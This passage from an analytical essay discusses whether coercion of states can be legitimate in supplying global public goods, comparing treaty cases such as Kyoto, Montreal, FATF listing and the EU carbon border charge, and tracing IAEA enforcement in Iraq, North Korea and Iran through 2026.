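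Outcasting depends on having a benefit to withhold. Since no state can be excluded from a stable climate, the members of a climate treaty have to withhold something else, such as trade, and lose it themselves. Outcasting is easiest to justify against a member that has broken the rules of a group while enjoying its benefits. An outsider may reply that it never asked for those benefits. If it was already trading with the members, losing that trade would also leave it worse off than before, which reopens the dispute about baselines.

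Stilz would let her climate authority order members to impose trade sanctions but not interfere directly in a state's rule over its own territory. She acknowledges that the evidence for sanctions is modest, since even the more optimistic studies find that they produce compliance in about a third of cases. She expects them to work mainly by discouraging industries from moving to countries with weaker rules and, over time, by weakening the fossil fuel companies that block climate policy at home. She also expects them to work better alongside aid that creates new industries and jobs.

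### Does coercion lead to a world state?

Some authors think this middle position is unstable. The political theorist Pavel Dufek has argued that a strong commitment to the equal moral standing of all people requires a world state. Henrik Skaug Sætra bases his case for world government on Hobbes's view that people can't rely on one another's promises without a common power to enforce them.

The worry about enforcement is that it would require something close to a world state. Suppose a country ignores a ruling and the others impose tariffs. If it ignores those too, they must either give up or do something harsher. To be certain of winning, an institution would need more force than the strongest state and would have to stop that state from using its own. It would then be close to holding the monopoly on legitimate force that Weber used to define a state. Treating states equally seems to require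 this too, because an institution that can coerce only weak states doesn't apply its rules to everyone.

The objection is right about the strongest states, but a penalty doesn't have to be irresistible to work. In the ten-state example, any penalty above 0.7 was enough to make an ordinary free rider contribute, and real governments also weigh consequences. A few states will defy the rules anyway, just as some people evade taxes in countries with well-armed police, but coercion without a world state can still change what many states do.

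Ganesh is more optimistic. Following Kant, he argues that properly constituted republics don't need an international executive, because the citizens who would have to fight and pay for a war will keep the peace, and their states can settle disputes in court. Yet the United States, a republic whose voters can remove their government, rejected the *Nicaragua* judgment and vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply.

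Even if a world state could enforce the rules on everyone, it might be too dangerous to create. The law professor Ilya Somin stresses that people can now escape a bad government by moving to another country, but they would have nowhere to go if a world state became a tyranny. Having many countries also lets people compare policies and learn from one another's mistakes. These are strong reasons against a world state even if its founders had good intentions, because later generations might be unable to undo it.

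The same concern applies, to a lesser degree, to an authority over a single subject. Nobody could move away from a bad global rule on emissions, but people could still choose between countries with different taxes, schools and courts. Somin's argument is therefore a reason to keep such an authority narrow and to make it possible to abolish. Stilz would require the continuing consent of what she calls "reasonable cooperators", meaning states that respect basic justice, represent their own people and are willing to take part in climate governance. If they withdrew it, she would take that as strong evidence that the regime had become illegitimate.

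### The objection from rule by the powerful

Without a world state, the countries with the largest markets will do most of the coercing. Stilz considers a climate club in which the United States, the EU and China write the rules and penalise other countries for breaking them. Even if the club solved the climate problem, she thinks those countries could justly complain. Most democratic theorists would deny that a benevolent dictator has legitimate authority just because he keeps order and protects people's rights. Her objection resembles Smith's concern about domination, though Stilz thinks an assembly of peoples could meet it.

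An assembly would separate the power to write the rules from the power to enforce them. Poorer countries would help decide what everyone owed, and the largest economies would use their market power to enforce it. But the assembly couldn't guarantee that anyone would carry out its sanctions against the United States or China. A small polluter that broke a fair rule would still have done wrong, even if a large one escaped punishment. If only small countries were punished, however, they would have good reason to doubt that the rule applied equally to all.

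### Conditions for legitimate coercion

Stilz, Shebaya and Ganesh agree that coercion must have an important enough aim, but they disagree about what that means. Stilz would allow coercion only for aims that are morally mandatory, such as protecting peoples whose land may become uninhabitable. Shebaya limits her global institutions to basic rights and matters of common concern. If an activity might leave a state's people at the mercy of distant polluters, Ganesh would let that state demand proof that the activity is harmless, without having to prove harm itself. This would let governments act before a disaster, but also penalise people for something that turns out to be safe.

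There is more agreement about necessity and proportion. Ganesh rules out any burden greater than the purpose requires. Shebaya would start with censure, fines and sanctions, and allow military intervention only as a last resort and in limited cases. Stilz is stricter about the means, because even against an unreasonable state she accepts only measures that don't interfere with its rule at home.

The sharpest disagreements concern costs and participation. Stilz thinks a country may reasonably refuse a scheme that sacrifices its development or leaves its miners with nothing, so a fair division of costs is part of what makes coercion legitimate. Ganesh treats the duty to cooperate as binding even when cooperation is costly. Stilz also wants those who face coercion to have a say before the rules take effect. If a government doesn't represent its people, she would look for others to speak for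 them, such as civil society groups. Ganesh accepts that a state may need to consult foreigners when it makes its rules, but he insists only on a court they can turn to afterwards.

Stilz also requires some form of public review to show that the refusal is unreasonable before anyone imposes a penalty. The ordinary free rider would probably lose both in that review and in Ganesh's court. The tenth state would have a better chance under Stilz's conditions, especially if it were poor and nobody had offered to help with its costs. In Ganesh's court, it would have to show that the measure had an improper purpose or went further than necessary.

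## What treaties with and without penalties have achieved

Governments don't attach penalties to treaties at random, so the effect of penalties is harder to isolate in the historical record than in the card games. But the record shows how governments behave when they have real industries to protect. The table compares seven cases.

| Case | Kind of good | Who consented | What refusal cost | What followed |
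|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox eradication, 1967–1980 | Weakest-link | Every infected country | Nothing | Eradication |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Total effort counts | Most states, but not the United States | Nothing for staying out or leaving | Canada left and world emissions kept rising |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Total effort counts | Every UN member by 2009 | Trade in the controlled chemicals | Near-complete phase-out |
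| Rules on terrorist financing | Weakest-link | About 40 members write them, and others commit under pressure | A place on a public list | Many new laws, often weakly applied |
| EU carbon border charge, 2026 | Total effort counts | The EU; Iceland and Norway from 2027 | A charge on certain exports | First payments due in 2027 |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | Partly weakest-link | Nobody can sign it yet | Nothing | Talks extended to May 2027 |
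| Shipping emissions framework, 2025 | Total effort counts | A majority approved the draft | Nothing, but supporters faced US threats | Two postponements |

### Smallpox

The WHO began its intensified smallpox campaign in 1967, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. No government faced a penalty for holding back. Ethiopia, one of the last infected countries, was reluctant because its health ministry was busy with malaria, but it began its campaign in 1971. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the effort during the Cold War, and the Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine.

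The campaign was voluntary only between states. In South Asia, vaccinators sometimes entered homes at night and vaccinated people by force.

Smallpox was also an unusually easy target. The vaccine was cheap, and infected people had a visible rash, so teams could find them and vaccinate everyone nearby. Polio is harder to trace because most infected people have no symptoms. The polio campaign started in 1988 on the same voluntary basis and still hasn't finished. In 2003, authorities in northern Nigeria suspended vaccination because of rumours about the vaccine, and the virus spread to countries that had been free of it. Consent may not be enough for every weakest-link good, even though it was for smallpox.

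### Kyoto and Canada's exit

The Kyoto Protocol limited rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012. As a penalty, a country that emitted 100 million tonnes too much would lose 130 million tonnes from its allowance for the next period. But each country had to agree to its next allowance, so it could hold out for a larger one or refuse to take one. The penalty also did not apply to countries that never joined or that left.

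Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but by 2009 they were about 17% above it. In December 2011, Canada gave notice that it would leave the treaty, and its environment minister said that meeting the target would cost about C$14 billion. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the commitment period ended. Canada therefore never became a member in breach, and the other members imposed no trade penalty on it.

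All 36 countries that remained bound by their Kyoto Protocol targets met them, nine of them by buying credits to cover emissions above their limits. Russia and much of eastern Europe complied easily because their heavy industry had collapsed in the 1990s. Compliance was also perfect partly because Canada, the country most likely to miss its target, had withdrawn. Global carbon dioxide emissions still grew by about half between 1990 and 2012.

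### Montreal: threats, payments and cheap substitutes

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Every UN member had joined by 2009, and the treaty now has 198 parties. They have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in spray cans and refrigerators.

The richest countries probably would have joined the Montreal Protocol even without its ban on trading ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members. In 1988, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the controls would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of well over $1 trillion, even if no other country acted. Substitutes turned out to be affordable, and the companies that made CFCs could sell those too.

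The trade ban mattered more to countries that imported CFCs or exported goods that used them. A small country without a CFC factory would have lost its suppliers by staying out. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and air-conditioned cars and joined in 1992, is often cited as an example.

India and China could make their own CFCs for very large home markets, so the trade ban threatened them less. Both held out for financial help. In 1990, the parties agreed to create a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs, and China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since approved projects worth more than $4 billion. Developing countries that used few CFCs also had ten more years to comply. Even Russia, which Barrett says gave way to the threat of trade restrictions, received foreign money to close its CFC factories.

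In 2016, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali to an amendment cutting hydrofluorocarbons, greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs. More than 160 parties have ratified it, although its ban on trading these gases with countries that haven't joined doesn't start until 2033. This suggests that affordable substitutes and payments can attract most states before any penalty takes effect. The threat may have helped too, since some states may have joined early because they expect the ban.

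Substitutes and payments probably did the most to persuade the largest producers to join. The threat of trade restrictions probably did more to bring in smaller trading countries and to stop CFC factories from moving to countries outside the treaty. Nobody can say exactly how much each contributed, because almost every state joined before the parties had to carry out the threat.

### Governing around treaties

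Krisch (2014), in *The Decay of Consent*, studied whether the demand for global public goods was pushing international law away from consent in antitrust, climate change and terrorist financing. International law remained mostly consensual in all three areas, but states increasingly bypassed it through informal bodies and unilateral rules, which often gave powerful states more control.

A cartel formed in one country can raise prices in another, and states have applied their own antitrust law to such conduct without a treaty. In 1945, an American appeals court ruled that US law could apply to agreements made abroad if they were intended to affect US imports and actually affected them. The EU later claimed similar authority, while attempts to add competition rules to the WTO failed. A company that wants to sell in a large market has to follow that market's rules, whether or not its own government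 agreed to them.

Unilateral action works less well for the climate, because polluting industries can move abroad. From 2007, several Western governments also tried to get the UN Security Council to treat climate change as a threat to peace. Many states objected, and Krisch notes that the Council's 2011 statement did not describe it as one.

Of the three areas he studied, Krisch found the greatest departure from state consent in terrorist financing, where the Security Council's Resolution 1373 bound every UN member. An informal body then did much to get states to comply. He chose all three areas because he expected pressure for change there, and he warns that they are too few to support a definitive account of international law.

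### The Financial Action Task Force

The informal body is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which governments founded in 1989 to fight money laundering and expanded after 2001 to cover terrorist financing. *International Regulatory Convergence Through Soft Law* (Turner, 2014) credits it with considerable success in harmonising national rules, although it has no explicit authority under international law. States had long failed to agree on a general definition of terrorism, but most jurisdictions that committed to the FATF's definition of terrorist financing have written it into their own laws, according to *The Lexicon of Terror* (Zarate and Watson, 2022).

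The FATF publishes a "grey list" of countries that have weak controls but have agreed to fix them by set dates, and a "blacklist" of more serious cases. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) reports that the blacklist still consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar after the October 2026 meeting. The FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and has warned that it may do the same for Myanmar if the country doesn't make progress by February 2027. The grey list shrank from the 22 jurisdictions reported in Business Standard's *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list* (2026) to 18 by the end of October.

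Côte d'Ivoire was one of the four countries that left the FATF's grey list in October. After being listed two years earlier, it tightened its supervision of banks, made it easier to find out who owns companies and prosecuted more financial crime. Grey-listing doesn't oblige banks to stop doing business with a country, but allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026) notes that foreign banks may examine its transactions more closely, which causes delays and raises costs.

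This partly solves the problem that punishment is itself a public good, because foreign banks become more careful to protect themselves and no government has to give up its own trade to punish a listed country. The method works best on countries that need foreign banks and can carry out the reforms. North Korea has resisted it for years. A threat can also produce a new law more easily than trained investigators to enforce it. The FATF's president said in October 2026 that 84% of the outcomes it had assessed in the least developed countries were rated low for effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

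Côte d'Ivoire formally agreed to its reform plan, but refusing would have been expensive. In *Comment on Nico Krisch* (2014), Benvenisti and Downs argue that consent was never much of an obstacle to powerful states. They quote the legal scholar Joseph Weiler, who compared most states' consent to a computer user clicking "I Agree" on Microsoft's terms and conditions. Ginsburg similarly thinks the older treaty system hid power rather than removing it. If they are right, Krisch overstates how much has changed, because many earlier treaties were less voluntary than they looked.

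Benvenisti and Downs also think weaker states may gain when powerful governments exercise power openly, since those governments then have to answer critics and give reasons. They warn against treating the move away from consent as permanent and expect a declining great power to return to formal institutions to preserve its influence. Recent American policy doesn't fit that prediction well. Club de Madrid's *Governing Global Public Goods* (2026) points out that the WTO's appeals body can't hear cases because the United States blocked the appointment of judges, and that the United States, the WHO's largest contributor, is leaving that organization.

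### The EU's carbon border charge

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism makes importers pay for the carbon dioxide emitted in producing iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. The charge has applied to imports since 1 January 2026. Companies that import less than 50 tonnes of these goods a year are exempt, but the exemption does not cover electricity or hydrogen (Mondaq, *Operationalisation And Simplification Of The EU CBAM*, 2026). Iceland and Norway will apply the charge at their own borders from January 2027 (The Brussels Times, *Iceland, Norway align with EU's carbon border policy*, 2026).

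An importer needs one certificate for each tonne of carbon dioxide. The certificate price follows the EU's own carbon market. SteelOrbis' *EU CBAM certificate price rises to €82.32 for Q3 2026* (2026) gives the latest figure. Importers can deduct any carbon price the producer has already paid at home. If a foreign steelmaker has paid €20 a tonne to its own government, the importer owes about €62 a tonne, before other deductions. A government that starts charging for carbon therefore keeps money that would otherwise go to Europe.

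In November 2026, SteelOrbis' *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* listed the carbon markets of Türkiye, China, India, South Korea and the United Kingdom among those that qualify for the deduction. Only carbon costs that producers actually paid can be deducted, not those covered by free permits or refunds.

Türkiye passed a climate law in July 2025 and issued rules for its carbon market in August 2026. *Navigating The 2026 Carbon Frontier* (2026), by the Turkish law firm Hergüner Bilgen Üçer, presents both as part of the country's response to EU climate policy. This fits the idea that the EU's charge puts useful pressure on other governments. But Türkiye also has its own target of net-zero emissions by 2053, and China and South Korea had carbon markets before the EU adopted the charge.

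Nobody has paid the CBAM charge yet. Certificates go on sale on 1 February 2027, and SteelOrbis' *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable* gives 30 September as the deadline for surrendering the first ones. The charge is also the kind of tariff that Nordhaus found too weak to sustain a climate club.

### The Pandemic Agreement

The World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after critics claimed that it would let the WHO impose lockdowns. The agreement includes a clause denying the WHO any authority to change a country's laws or to order travel bans, vaccination mandates or lockdowns, so states that join keep their legal sovereignty over these matters.

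The clause answered one objection, but the treaty is still not open for signature because its annex on sharing dangerous pathogens is unfinished. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data in return for fair access to vaccines and treatments. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, rich countries want users of the genetic data to remain anonymous. Developing countries would then have no guarantee of getting the vaccines that companies make from it. In November 2026, governments repeated their aim of finishing the annex by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

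Protection from pandemics is a public good, but poorer countries have some bargaining power because they can withhold virus samples, just as companies can withhold vaccines. The sovereignty clause does not settle the dispute over sharing samples and vaccines.

### Shipping and threats against supply

The draft Net-Zero Framework of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, would tighten limits on emissions from ships' fuel and charge ships that exceed them. It would cover large ocean-going ships, which produce more than 85% of the industry's emissions, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026).

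A reluctant country would find it hard to free-ride on this scheme. A two-thirds majority can adopt the rules, which then take effect unless enough members object, and ports can enforce them against any ship that visits. An opponent therefore has a strong reason to prevent adoption.

IMO members approved the draft Net-Zero Framework in April 2025. National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026) reports that before the adoption vote that October, the Trump administration threatened to retaliate against countries that supported it. The possible measures included visa restrictions, port fees and sanctions on officials. Members then voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year. It is unclear from the vote how many governments gave in to the threats, because Saudi Arabia, Russia and other oil producers had their own reasons to oppose the framework.

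In March 2026, the United States called on the IMO to drop the framework. The draft survived that spring's meeting. Nearly 100 delegations spoke there, according to MarineLink's *IMO Progresses Net Zero Framework* (2026). By November, however, several delegations were arguing that mandatory contributions fell outside the relevant treaty, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026).

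On 4 December 2026, IMO members deferred the decision again. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) reports that most countries supported the core design, but disagreements from a handful blocked progress. The next talks will reopen fuel targets members had already agreed. The expected start has slipped from 2027 to 2029, according to Schuler's *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (2026).

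In the economic models, states use penalties to make free riders contribute, but here the United States threatened states that wanted to contribute. Its threats against this agreement had force because of its market power, which would also make it a valuable enforcer of a climate club. Anyone who defends coercion because it helps supply public goods has to account for states using it to block them.

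### What these cases can prove

Smallpox was eradicated without penalties against states, so a global public good doesn't always require them. The Montreal Protocol does penalise countries outside it, and every country still joined without a world state to compel them.

Proving that the penalties caused the success is much harder. States usually join treaties they expect to keep, so good compliance may only mean that the treaty required little or that reluctant states stayed away. Negotiators may also agree on penalties more readily when compliance is easy, because few governments expect to face them. Penalties and success would then appear together even if the penalties had no effect. It is also possible to underestimate penalties, because a threat that works may never have to be carried out and can then look unnecessary.

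Comparing the same country's decisions under different treaties removes some of these differences. The United States and Canada both joined the Montreal Protocol and stayed, but the United States never ratified Kyoto and Canada withdrew from it. Their legal sovereignty was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. Kyoto lacked the Montreal Protocol's trade penalties, but it would also have cost both countries far more, so the comparison doesn't show which of these mattered.

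The EU's border charge may provide better evidence because some exporters depend much more on the European market than others. If governments whose steelmakers sell heavily to Europe adopt carbon prices sooner than similar governments whose steelmakers don't, the charge is a likely reason. Researchers would still have to check whether those governments had already planned to price carbon.

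## How the International Atomic Energy Agency gets states to comply

Nuclear weapons led to the boldest proposal so far for forcing states to accept international control of a technology, but it failed within a few years. Under the system that governments built afterwards, inspections require the consent of the state being inspected, and it is up to other states to impose penalties.

### The Baruch Plan

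In June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan to take dangerous nuclear work away from national governments. An international authority would own or control every activity that could lead to a bomb, from uranium mining to enrichment. Countries could still do safer work, such as medical research, under licence from the authority.

The plan drew on a report that two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, had overseen that spring. The report argued that inspection alone wouldn't be enough. If countries may enrich uranium for power stations, an inspector who finds an enrichment plant still has to work out what its owners mean to do with the uranium. Under a ban on countries owning such plants, finding one would itself prove a violation.

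Baruch added penalties. He left governments to set them but insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them, so states would have agreed in advance to penalties they couldn't later block. The authority would still have fallen well short of a world state, because it would have had a monopoly over one technology but not over force.

The Soviet Union proposed that states first ban nuclear weapons and destroy the existing ones, all of which were American. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would have kept its bombs until the new controls were working, while foreign inspectors travelled around the Soviet Union. The Soviet government also refused to give up its veto, which was its main protection in a UN where the United States could usually count on a majority. The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet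 Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

The plan needed the consent of the states it was meant to restrain, and better terms might not have secured that consent. Stalin already had a bomb programme, and it is far from certain that Congress would have handed over the American one.

### What replaced it

President Eisenhower proposed a more modest agency in 1953, and governments founded the IAEA in 1957. It was meant to spread peaceful nuclear technology and check that nobody used its help to make weapons. It doesn't own mines or enrichment plants, and its statute doesn't change the Security Council's veto.

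Most states' duty to accept inspection comes from a later agreement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. The NPT lets the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China) keep their weapons but commits them to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to put all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, which are inspections and accounting to check that none is diverted to weapons. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology. A member may leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

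### From a declaration to the Security Council

Each of these other members signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, declares its nuclear material and facilities, and keeps accounts of the material. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they find, take samples, and install seals and cameras. In 2025, they spent more than 14,000 days in the field at over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

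This works well for declared material but much less well for a secret plant. In 1997, the IAEA therefore introduced the Additional Protocol, under which a state discloses more, including work that involves no nuclear material, such as making centrifuge parts. Inspectors can also visit more places at short notice. The protocol is a separate agreement that a state may refuse. Iran signed it in 2003 but never ratified it, and stopped applying it in February 2021. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) concludes that without the protocol the agency can't give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared nuclear activities.

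If inspectors find a serious problem, the Director General reports it to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. The Board can find a state in non-compliance by majority vote, and no member has a veto. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's statute, the Board then calls on the state to correct the non-compliance and reports the case to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The statute's wording is that the Board "shall" report, but it sets no deadline.

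The IAEA has few penalties of its own. The Board can cut off the agency's technical help and ask for equipment back. It can also recommend suspending a state's membership rights, but suspension takes a two-thirds majority in the General Conference, where all IAEA members vote. Wasil (2024) emphasises in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that serious enforcement therefore depends on the Security Council and on powerful states. He finds the same weakness in the body that polices the ban on chemical weapons. That body suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, but stricter measures failed in the Security Council, where Russia supported Syria.

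Suppliers can also apply pressure. In 1974, India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts what its members sell. Since 1992, its members have generally refused to sell reactors or fuel to countries outside the five nuclear powers unless the buyer puts all its nuclear material under safeguards. In the 1970s, the United States also pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which both relied on it for protection, to stop work that could have led to weapons.

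### Iraq: inspection under compulsion

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha. The inspectors looked only at what Iraq had declared, and they missed a bomb programme that Iraqi scientists were working on partly in other buildings on the same site.

The full programme became known after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. In Resolution 687, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear weapons work and let the IAEA and a special UN commission inspect any location they chose. Iraq formally accepted, but it had just lost a war, and the sanctions imposed after it invaded Kuwait would not be lifted until it disarmed. Iraq still resisted inspection, and in September 1991 its forces trapped inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days to stop them leaving with documents about the weapons programme. The inspectors kept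 the documents, and by early 1994 the IAEA had removed the last known weapons-usable material.

Coercion worked in Iraq where ordinary safeguards had failed, but it required a defeated country and a Security Council in which no permanent member vetoed the measures. The sanctions also contributed to severe hardship for ordinary Iraqis, who had no say in the weapons programme.

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. They returned in November 2002 and by March 2003 had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded anyway. An American search team later supported the inspectors' finding, concluding that the programme had ended in 1991. The IAEA could not punish Iraq, nor could it restrain the United States, the strongest enforcer.

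### North Korea: from breach to withdrawal

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in 1992. Samples soon suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. When the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's Board found North Korea in non-compliance in April 1993 and reported it to the Security Council, which only called on it to cooperate.

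North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In June 1994, the Board cut off most technical aid, and three days later North Korea left the IAEA but stayed in the NPT. That October, it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two reactors less suited to making bomb material.

The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December. In January 2003, it again announced its withdrawal from the NPT, claiming only one day of the old notice period was left. NPT members have never settled whether the withdrawal was valid. Even a lawful exit wouldn't have excused the earlier breaches, but the IAEA had lost access to the country.

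North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006, and the Security Council responded with sanctions. North Korea has since tested five more. The sanctions have hurt its economy and probably slowed its nuclear programme, but they haven't reversed it. The exit clause let a member in breach opt out of further inspection when inspection mattered most.

### India, Pakistan and Israel: the outsiders

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, so their weapons do not breach it. All three have accepted inspections at particular facilities, usually because a foreign supplier required it, but not at their weapons sites. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, while Israel has never confirmed that it has them.

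Because India had stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it lost much of its access to foreign reactors and fuel after its 1974 nuclear explosion. The Security Council condemned India's and Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests and urged both countries to join the treaty, but imposed no sanctions. The United States did impose sanctions, but lifted most of them by the end of 2001, when it wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

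In 2008, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule that buyers must accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. India agreed to open its civilian reactors to inspection but kept its military ones closed. The United States had pushed for the exemption, partly because it wanted India as a partner. India thus kept its nuclear weapons and still got most of the trade that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty receive for giving them up, although it had never joined the treaty.

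### Iran: in breach, then under attack

Iran's safeguards agreement has been in force since 1974. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, after the discovery of secret nuclear work, and the Council imposed several rounds of sanctions. In a 2015 deal, Iran accepted wider inspections and limits on enrichment in exchange for relief from sanctions. The IAEA reported that Iran was keeping to those limits, but the United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran began exceeding the limits the following year.

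On 12 June 2025, the Board again found Iran in non-compliance. Space War's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) reports 19 votes for the resolution, three against and 11 abstentions. The resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), concerns Iran's failure since 2019 to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. The agency linked the sites to a secret programme that had ended in the early 2000s. The Board found that the IAEA could not verify that no material had been diverted, but it did not find that Iran was building a bomb. It postponed reporting the matter to the Security Council.

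Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The Security Council had authorised neither attack. Israel claimed self-defence, but many international lawyers rejected that claim. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

The attacks also stopped anyone outside Iran from counting its enriched uranium. Just before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, and it had verified 432.9 kg of this. If all of the uranium was at 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs. The IAEA's benchmark for one weapon is 25 kg of uranium-235, so Iran would have enough for about ten weapons if it enriched the uranium further.

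UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025 under a procedure that recalls Baruch's objection to the veto. Under the 2015 deal, any participant could complain that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that suspension, so no member could use its veto to stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany made the complaint that August. The United Nations' *10,001st Meeting* records Denmark's explanation that it voted against continuing the relief because of Iran's non-compliance.

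Iran had accepted this procedure, which makes the case for penalizing it stronger than it would be against a state that had not. But the United States had abandoned the deal first, so Iran could argue that the other side had already broken it. Russia and China deny that the sanctions are back in force. A state can therefore lose its protection in the Security Council and still have large trading partners that refuse to enforce the sanctions.

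### What has happened to inspections in Iran

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran at the end of June 2025 for their safety. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation. In September, the agency and Iran agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the agency's Board passed another resolution against Iran. Newsday reports that by February 2026 inspectors had still visited every undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant under construction.

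The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and verification stopped. Satellite images analysed by the IAEA showed damage to the entrance buildings of an enrichment plant at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy water plant. Inspectors returned in early June, but only to the Bushehr nuclear power station. Iran gave the agency no information about any of its other declared facilities, and the agency didn't know the exact location of a fourth enrichment plant.

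Iran and the United States signed a memorandum that June to end the war. Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that inspections would go ahead, but they did not take place over the summer. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran's ambassador, Najafi, accused the United States of resuming its attacks three weeks after the signing.

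On 9 September 2026, the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. The resolution's sponsors said in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) that the statute required the report, and that the Board had repeatedly deferred it since June 2025 to give Iran more time. Russia and China voted against the resolution but could not block it. The Arms Control Association said in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) that Security Council action was unlikely because both countries have a veto there. In October, they tried to stop the Council from discussing the matter but failed, because the veto doesn't apply to procedural votes.

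Inspectors visited Bushehr again in September, which Murphy reports was their only inspection of the quarter. On 13 November, the IAEA repeated that it couldn't confirm that Iran had diverted none of its declared nuclear material, and suggested gradual steps towards resuming inspections, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. On 29 November, the head of Iran's nuclear organisation said that the agency couldn't demand access to attacked or threatened sites until it condemned the strikes, Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* reports. By the start of December, the bombed sites had gone almost eighteen months without an inspection.

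Iran argues that it cannot safely perform its duties. Najafi invokes the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties' rules on impossibility and fundamental changes of circumstances, and points out that the IAEA withdrew first. Western governments reply, in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), that the agency sees no current technical or nuclear safety reason to stay away.

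Najafi's argument is strongest for damaged buildings that might be bombed again. It doesn't explain why Iran can't send the IAEA a written account of its uranium. Iran may fear that such an account would tell its enemies where to strike, and after two rounds of attacks, that fear isn't absurd. But secrecy would also help a government that wanted to build a bomb, and the attacks have made it harder to tell these two motives apart.

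### Did the system work?

In 1963, President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. About 190 states have joined the NPT, and most have never given the IAEA reason to find them non-compliant.

One explanation is that few states could have built a bomb anyway. Natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235, and enriching it to the roughly 90% used in weapons takes equipment that few countries can make. Producing plutonium requires a reactor and a plant to separate it from the spent fuel. Inspectors therefore have large, rare facilities to watch, and a small group of suppliers can withhold equipment that other states need.

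Most states also gain from the bargain. Argentina and Brazil ended their rival nuclear programmes around 1990 and created a joint agency to inspect each other. Each was safer if the other had no bomb, and neither needed a threat from the Security Council to recognise this. Their situation was closer to the coordination problems that Helfer thinks binding rules handle best than to the problem of paying for a stable climate.

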